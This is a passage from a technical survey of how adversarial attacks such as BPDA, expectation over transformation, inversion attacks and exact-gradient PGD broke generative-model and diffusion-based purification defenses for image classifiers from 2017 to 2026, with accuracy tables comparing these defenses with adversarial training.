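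The same method had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. It was less effective here possibly because the identity is a worse approximation for Defense-GAN, whose output can be anywhere in the generator's range, while PixelDefend's must stay close to its input. BPDA seems to have worked better on harder images. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports a 59% drop in Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. In their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other attackers, since they had broken it "only partially".

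### Invert-and-Classify and the overpowered attack

The team that fully broke Defense-GAN in 2019 had independently proposed almost the same defense. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as Invert-and-Classify, which uses gradient descent to find a code $z^*$ whose image $G(z^*)$ is close to the input, then classifies $G(z^*)$. If $G(z^*)$ is at a distance of $\eta$ or more from the input, the defense refuses to classify the input.

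A version proposed for datasets such as ImageNet, where good generators were hard to train, uses an untrained network. The defender keeps the latent code fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles the input image. As with Defense-GAN, running too many steps also reconstructs the perturbation. This version kept 30% to 50% accuracy under BIM, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 71% to between 35% and 50%.

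Ilyas and colleagues then asked how badly an attacker could ever hurt such a defense. Suppose that the attacker moves an image $x$ to $x'$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$, and that both pass the rejection rule. Let $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ be their projections. Each projection is within $\eta$ of its own input, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le \|G(z) - x\| + \|x - x'\| + \|x' - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \epsilon.$$

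Every successful attack therefore implies that the range contains two images, at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart, that the classifier treats differently. The worst such pair gives an upper limit on the damage:

$$\max_{z, z'} \|C(G(z)) - C(G(z'))\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 \le (2\eta + \epsilon)^2,$$

where $C$ gives the classifier's output probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues call the search for this pair an "overpowered" attack, because it lets the attacker choose both images and assumes that the projection lands wherever it does the most harm. The limit holds only for the true maximum, though. Gradient methods may miss the worst pair, so a failed search wouldn't prove that the defense is safe.

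They tried the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, with a classifier that labels each face male or female. They allowed the two faces in each pair an average squared difference of about 0.0002 per color value. After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the pairs were close enough, and in 57% of those the classifier gave the two faces different labels. Many of the faces had features of both classes and looked ambiguous even to people, so it isn't clear that the classifier was wrong about them. A clearer fault was that its confidence changed abruptly between two nearly identical pictures.

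None of these pairs changed the label given by the full pipeline, including the projection. Athalye and colleagues had confirmed this, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed it to the same imprecision that had protected Defense-GAN. A table in their paper nevertheless lists 0% accuracy for the defended classifier under the overpowered attack, which is consistent with this result only if the table assumes a perfect projection. Even in 2017, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they would not want the defense's security to depend on noise from the projection step. They preferred to train the classifier on the pairs, after which only 22% of the pairs found by a new search received different labels.

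### Making the attack survive imprecise projection

In the 2019 version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues adapted the overpowered attack for use against Defense-GAN. They fixed one member of the pair as the original test image $x$ and searched for a code $z$ whose image is close to $x$ and misclassified. This is similar to the 2018 search inside the generator's range, but they also looked for an image that the classifier would still get wrong after the projection had moved it a little.

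For this they used expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for fooling classifiers in the physical world. A camera never sees an object twice from exactly the same angle or in the same light, so a perturbation made for one view usually fails in the next. They therefore optimized the average result over a whole distribution $T$ of random transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

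$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

so the attacker can estimate it by drawing some transformations at each step and averaging their gradients. In the best-known demonstration they 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface. A classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, and a turtle in only two.

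Against Defense-GAN, the imprecise projection takes the place of the changing viewpoint. Ilyas and colleagues imitated it with random noise and solved

$$\max_z \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(C\!\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] + \lambda\left(0.0051 - \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784}\right).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true label $y$, so it is positive when the classifier errs. The vector $\tau$ is random noise, which the formula rescales to length $\sigma$. At each step the attack draws 100 noise vectors and averages the loss over them. The aim is to find an image that the classifier mislabels throughout a neighborhood of radius about $\sigma$, so that the projection can miss it by that much and still return a misclassified image.

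The last term enforces the budget. While $G(z)$ is within the budget, the bracket is positive and the minimization drives the penalty weight $\lambda$ toward zero. If $G(z)$ is outside it, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ grows until the attack moves $G(z)$ back toward $x$. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate through Defense-GAN's search. Unlike BPDA, this attack also doesn't have to run the projection at every step, because it uses noise in place of the projection.

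Ilyas and colleagues tested two settings of the defense on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Projection steps | Restarts | Noise length $\sigma$ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 | 10 | 1 to 3.5, chosen per image | 5% |

Athalye and colleagues had used the 20,000-step setting when BPDA left 55% accuracy. With the same defense and distortion limit, the new attack left 3%, so the earlier 55% had reflected a weakness of BPDA.

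Samangouei and colleagues originally used 200 steps. With so few steps, reconstructions of the same image vary a lot between runs, so the attack needed much more noise. Ilyas and colleagues tried six noise lengths for each image. If they counted an image as broken whenever any of the six versions fooled the defense, some successes may have come from lucky draws of the random starting codes, and a single attempt would succeed somewhat less often. The defense would probably still fail, since only 5% of the images survived.

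### How large was the budget?

A normalized distortion of 0.0051 is larger than it looks, because it corresponds to an ordinary $\ell_2$ distance of 0.0051 × 784, or about 4.0. The squared distance is about 16, the same as turning 16 pixels from fully black to fully white. In the right place, those pixels might be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. Fooling the undefended classifier took a mean distance of only 1.45, equivalent to turning about two pixels from black to white.

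This budget of 4.0 is reasonable by the original paper's standards. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$ can change every pixel by 0.3, for an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. Samangouei and colleagues also claimed near-perfect accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack with no limit on distance. An attack that leaves 3% to 5% accuracy at a distance of 4.0 refutes those claims.

Ilyas and colleagues' result for Defense-GAN doesn't cover smaller distances, though they used smaller ones elsewhere in the same paper. They improved PGD adversarial training on MNIST by alternating it with training on pairs from the overpowered attack, and tested the result at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1.5 and 2.5. Under a 100-step PGD attack, ordinary PGD training kept 90% accuracy at 1.5 and 76% at 2.5, while their version kept 96% and 95%. Their version's figures are somewhat suspect, because the classifier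 was trained for a budget of 1.5 but lost only about one point at 2.5. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of insensitivity to the budget as a warning sign.

The 2018 and 2019 attacks on Defense-GAN were published without its accuracy at distances of 1.5 and 2.5, so it can't be compared directly with the 90% and 76% from PGD training. The 2018 search inside the generator's range found adversarial images at a mean distance of about 2.1, but the real projection made them harmless. Images that survive the projection presumably have to be farther from the original, so Defense-GAN may keep a good part of its accuracy at 1.5 and perhaps some at 2.5.

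## Explanations of the failure and the purifiers that followed, 2020-2026

Ilyas and colleagues cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% without computing a gradient through its search for a latent code. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) found a way to approximate that gradient with little computation and used the resulting attack to study why the defense fails.

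### The inversion attack

To get the gradient, an attacker has to know how the chosen code $z^*$ moves when the input $x$ changes. Calculus gives an exact answer. The reconstruction error $l(z, x) = \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$ has zero slope at its minimum, and the slope must remain zero as $x$ changes and $z^*$ follows it, so

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = -\left(\nabla^2_{zz}\, l\right)^{-1} \nabla_x \nabla_z\, l.$$

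Inverting this matrix of second derivatives at every attack step is expensive, and differentiating through a search of several hundred steps tends to make the gradient vanish. Chen and colleagues use a much shorter path:

1. Run the ordinary search to find $z^*$.
2. Back away from $z^*$ with five steps of gradient ascent, which make the reconstruction worse.
3. Take five steps of gradient descent to return to $z^*$.
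4. Differentiate through these last five steps only.

As a toy example, suppose that the generator outputs its code, a single number, unchanged, so that $G(z) = z$. The best code is then $z^* = x$, and the true derivative is 1. If each descent step halves the distance to $x$, differentiating through five steps gives $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 0.97, however long the original search took. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each extra step adds one more term of a series for the exact derivative.

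They tested the attack on MNIST with Carlini and Wagner's objective. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ distance the attack needed against Defense-GAN. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the figures in parentheses are halved to match the 0–1 scale.

| Latent dimensions | Inversion attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 (2.9) | 11.60 (5.8) |
| 16 | 5.64 (2.8) | 9.24 (4.6) |
| 32 | 5.57 (2.8) | 7.13 (3.6) |

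BPDA does worst when the generator has few latent dimensions, because it treats the purifier as the identity function. A generator with eight latent dimensions reproduces the input poorly, so BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at an image $G(z^*)$ that is far from $x$. The purified image can also move in at most eight independent directions, while BPDA treats every pixel as free to change. Much of each BPDA step therefore enlarges the perturbation without bringing the purified image closer to a wrong label. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did in 2018 because Athalye and colleagues used a generator with 128 latent dimensions.

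The task was only to tell 3s from 5s, so these distances aren't directly comparable with results on all ten digits. Still, a mean distance of 2.8 suggests that Defense-GAN resists many attacks at a budget of 1.5. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it protected the classifier about as well as adversarial training did. So the defense seems to have given some real robustness on simple digits.

### Holes in the latent space

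Chen and colleagues then examined the images that Defense-GAN passed to the classifier after successful attacks. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class, although projection was meant to produce images that look like normal digits. The researchers concluded that the latent space has "holes", codes from which the generator produces images unlike any in its training data.

They added a penalty to the reconstruction error to try to keep the search out of the holes. A GAN's training codes come from a standard normal distribution, so the penalty grew when the coordinates of $z^*$ did not look like draws from that distribution. The generator still produced images that belonged to no class.

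Such a check might fail for a simple reason. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, then $z_1 \cos\theta + z_2 \sin\theta$ also follows that distribution for any fixed angle $\theta$. As $\theta$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the code moves smoothly from $z_1$, which might produce a 3, to $z_2$, which might produce a 5, and every code in between looks like a typical draw.

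A more powerful generator can weaken a defense. Chen and colleagues also attacked Analysis by Synthesis, which trains a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model reconstructs the input best. The mean distance needed to fool it fell from 4.85 with eight latent dimensions to 3.90 with 32, on their pixel scale. With 32 dimensions, the model trained only on 3s could also reconstruct 5s.

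### Why the range must contain such images

A path like the one from a 3 to a 5 exists between any two images the generator can produce. The latent space is connected, so a continuous path joins any two codes, and a continuous generator turns that path into a continuous path of images. The generator's range is therefore connected too. If real 3s and real 5s form two separate sets with a gap between them, the path from a 3 to a 5 has to cross the gap, where the images are neither real 3s nor real 5s. The classifier must also change its answer somewhere along the path, so the range contains nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently.

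Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved a version of this that takes probability into account. They assume that each class lies on its own surface, that real data are points on these surfaces plus a little noise, and that the classes are far apart compared with the noise. They first prove that, for a suitable threshold, the region where the data density exceeds the threshold contains all the surfaces, and no connected piece of that region contains more than one class.

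The second theorem concerns a continuous generator that draws its codes from a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussian distributions, for data that lie on $n_X$ separate surfaces. If $n_Z < n_X$, the generator's high-density region has a different number of pieces from the data's, so the generator gives high density to at least one point where the data have low density. A generator with a single Gaussian, trained on ten kinds of digit, meets this condition.

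Jang and colleagues proposed using one Gaussian per class and training each on its own class. They tested this on three sets of points in the plane, shaped as two moons, spirals and circles, but not on images. They moved points off the curves by 0.2 and measured how far the projection landed from the original point. The average error fell from 0.65 to 0.15 on the moons, from 1.52 to 0.44 on the spirals and from 0.70 to 0.18 on the circles. Part of the gain may come from the new method also starting a search in every class. The remedy leaves the range connected, because every Gaussian extends over the whole latent space. It only makes the images between classes less probable, and Defense-GAN's search doesn't take probability into account.

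None of this proves that the in-between images lie close to real ones. A classifier's output could in principle change only in the middle of the gap, too far from any real image for an attacker limited to small changes to reach. Whether it does has to be tested. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues had already searched the generator's range and found misclassified images close to real digits.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found such images for larger datasets. The attack changes the latent code of a generator that also receives the class label, which should keep the true class the same. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had 50.2% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 8.5% under this attack. A classifier trained on the latent-code attack instead had 26.7% accuracy against it but only 3.2% against ordinary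 PGD.

Small changes in the code can produce large changes in the pixels, so these attacks had no fixed pixel budget. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test with an $\ell_2$ limit, in which the attack could use only some of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10's image space. An ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy was 12% when the attack used the 500 directions along which real images vary most, and 22% when it used the 500 along which they vary least. A flat subspace is a crude model of the data manifold, but if adversarial images came mainly from leaving the manifold, we would expect the attack along the low-variance directions to be stronger, and it was weaker.

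### Purifying with diffusion models

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. A diffusion purifier first mixes the input with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; \varepsilon,$$

and then has the model remove the noise step by step. The noise should drown out the adversarial perturbation while leaving the main content visible. If $\alpha$ is too close to 1, the perturbation survives, and if it is too small, the model may reconstruct an image of a different class.

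The best-known method of this kind is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gives settings in which DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps, each running a large network, for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure doesn't search for a latent code, but it poses the same difficulties for an attacker as the older defenses. The gradient has to pass through a long chain of networks, and it changes with every draw of the noise.

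The attacker can average over the noise, as in expectation over transformation. The length of the chain is a harder problem, because ordinary differentiation stores the internal values of every network in the chain, which takes more memory than a GPU has. Early evaluations therefore approximated the gradient. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing those values, and reported 70.6% accuracy. Lee and Kim differentiated through a substitute process with fewer, longer steps, which cut the accuracy of the same kind of classifier to 46.8%.

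BPDA uses little memory but works badly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so BPDA's gradient no longer matches what they do. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into something less harmful.

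### Exact gradients by recomputing

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. On the backward pass, the attacker takes the last saved image, reruns one step with the same noise, computes that step's derivative, discards the network's internal values and moves to the previous step. Multiplying the derivatives gives the exact gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubled the running time but kept GPU memory use constant. In their test, ordinary differentiation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

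An exact gradient doesn't always help an attacker. When Song and colleagues differentiated through all of PixelDefend, the gradient vanished. Gradients through diffusion purifiers seem not to vanish, perhaps because each step changes the image only slightly.

Du and colleagues tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The attacks took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. The accuracies below combine 50 purification runs per image.

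| Purifier | Clean | BPDA | PGD with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93% | 86% | 42% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 91% | 76% | 35% |
| Energy-based model | 85% | 50% | 6% |

The energy-based model gives plausible images low energy, and its purifier takes 1,500 noisy steps toward lower energy. This method closely resembles PixelDefend, and exact gradients nearly eliminate its accuracy. They also reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 22% on 100 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 41% in its original evaluation.

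Li and colleagues had found much the same for CIFAR-10 in *ADBM* (2024). With a larger classifier, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.8%, compared with the 71.3% originally reported and the 51.1% that Lee and Kim had measured. More attack steps or noise draws did not reduce it further. DiffPure was therefore much less robust than first reported, but these attacks did not break it completely.

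Randomness in a defense can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Kang, Song and Li reported in *DiffAttack* (2023) that their attack left DiffPure with 47% accuracy. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the adversarial images, purified each one 50 more times and measured 62% accuracy. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run misclassifies the image, since that may happen by chance.

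Even an exact-gradient attack can stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies such attacks to purifiers for web-shop pages shown to AI agents. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 15 percentage points for one purifier and 2.5 for another.

### GAN-trained compressors

Some purifiers still use GANs, for example image compressors trained to produce realistic pictures. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation, and the decoder fills in plausible detail. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several learned compressors placed in front of an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

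One compressor, Hyperprior, had 78.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, about the same as on clean images. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, accuracy barely changed, so the original gradient had been no help to the attack. They then trained another network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradient for BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

HiFiC, a similar compressor trained with a GAN discriminator, had 11.8% accuracy under the strongest attack Räber and colleagues tried. The most robust compressor they tested at length, CRDR at its most realistic setting, had 62% accuracy on clean images, 36% after 10 PGD steps and 19% after 400, which is still weak for a defense. They argue that realism itself makes these defenses harder to attack. Their results support this, since the more realistic version of each compressor was more robust under the strongest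 attack.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Two papers from 2026 report some of the highest accuracies for purifiers under exact-gradient attacks. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure does, then steers the denoised image toward a point a short distance from the input. The steering has to stop early, because when it continued to the end, the model reconstructed the perturbation and accuracy under attack was close to zero. Defense-GAN also reconstructed the perturbation when its search ran too long.

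*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of an image and predicts them from the rest. Adversarial perturbations make these predictions worse, so the purifier adjusts the input to improve them. The strongest version also fine-tunes the model using the classifier's loss.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same type of classifier. AutoAttack is a standard set of automatic attacks. The first three rows are from Nguyen and colleagues, and the first is the adversarially trained network with the highest accuracy under both attacks in their comparison. They took DiffPure's PGD figure from Lee and Kim's approximate attack. The last row is from Dou and colleagues.

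| Defense | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |

The ranking depends on the attack. AutoAttack is the stronger of the two attacks against adversarial training but much weaker against the purifiers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates the robustness of diffusion models because of obfuscated gradients, yet they use it to compare their method with adversarial training and report a 12-point advantage. A fairer comparison would use the lowest figure for each defense, which is 63.4% for adversarial training, 62.1% for AMRM-Pure and 59.5% for NADD. Nguyen and colleagues also used AutoAttack for their ImageNet record of 44.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training.

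The purifiers do better than adversarial training on clean images, and they can protect a classifier without retraining it. NADD roughly matches adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with 85.3% accuracy under PGD compared with 83.8% to 86.1%. With a larger classifier and the $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, it trails by about 10 points under PGD.

Even the purifiers' lowest figures may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and steering for future work. AMRM-Pure, as its paper describes it, changes each pixel according to the sign of a gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the exact gradient through such a step is the same as if the purifier were the identity, apart from clipping. BPDA makes the same approximation. An attack that needs no gradients, such as SPSA, would be a useful check.

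*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any of the purifiers' PGD figures, but that result comes from a 20-step BPDA attack. DiffPure's results show that a high score under BPDA is weak evidence of a purifier's robustness.

Combining purification with adversarial training has not easily provided the benefits of both. Räber and colleagues put their realistic compressor in front of 11 leading robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.
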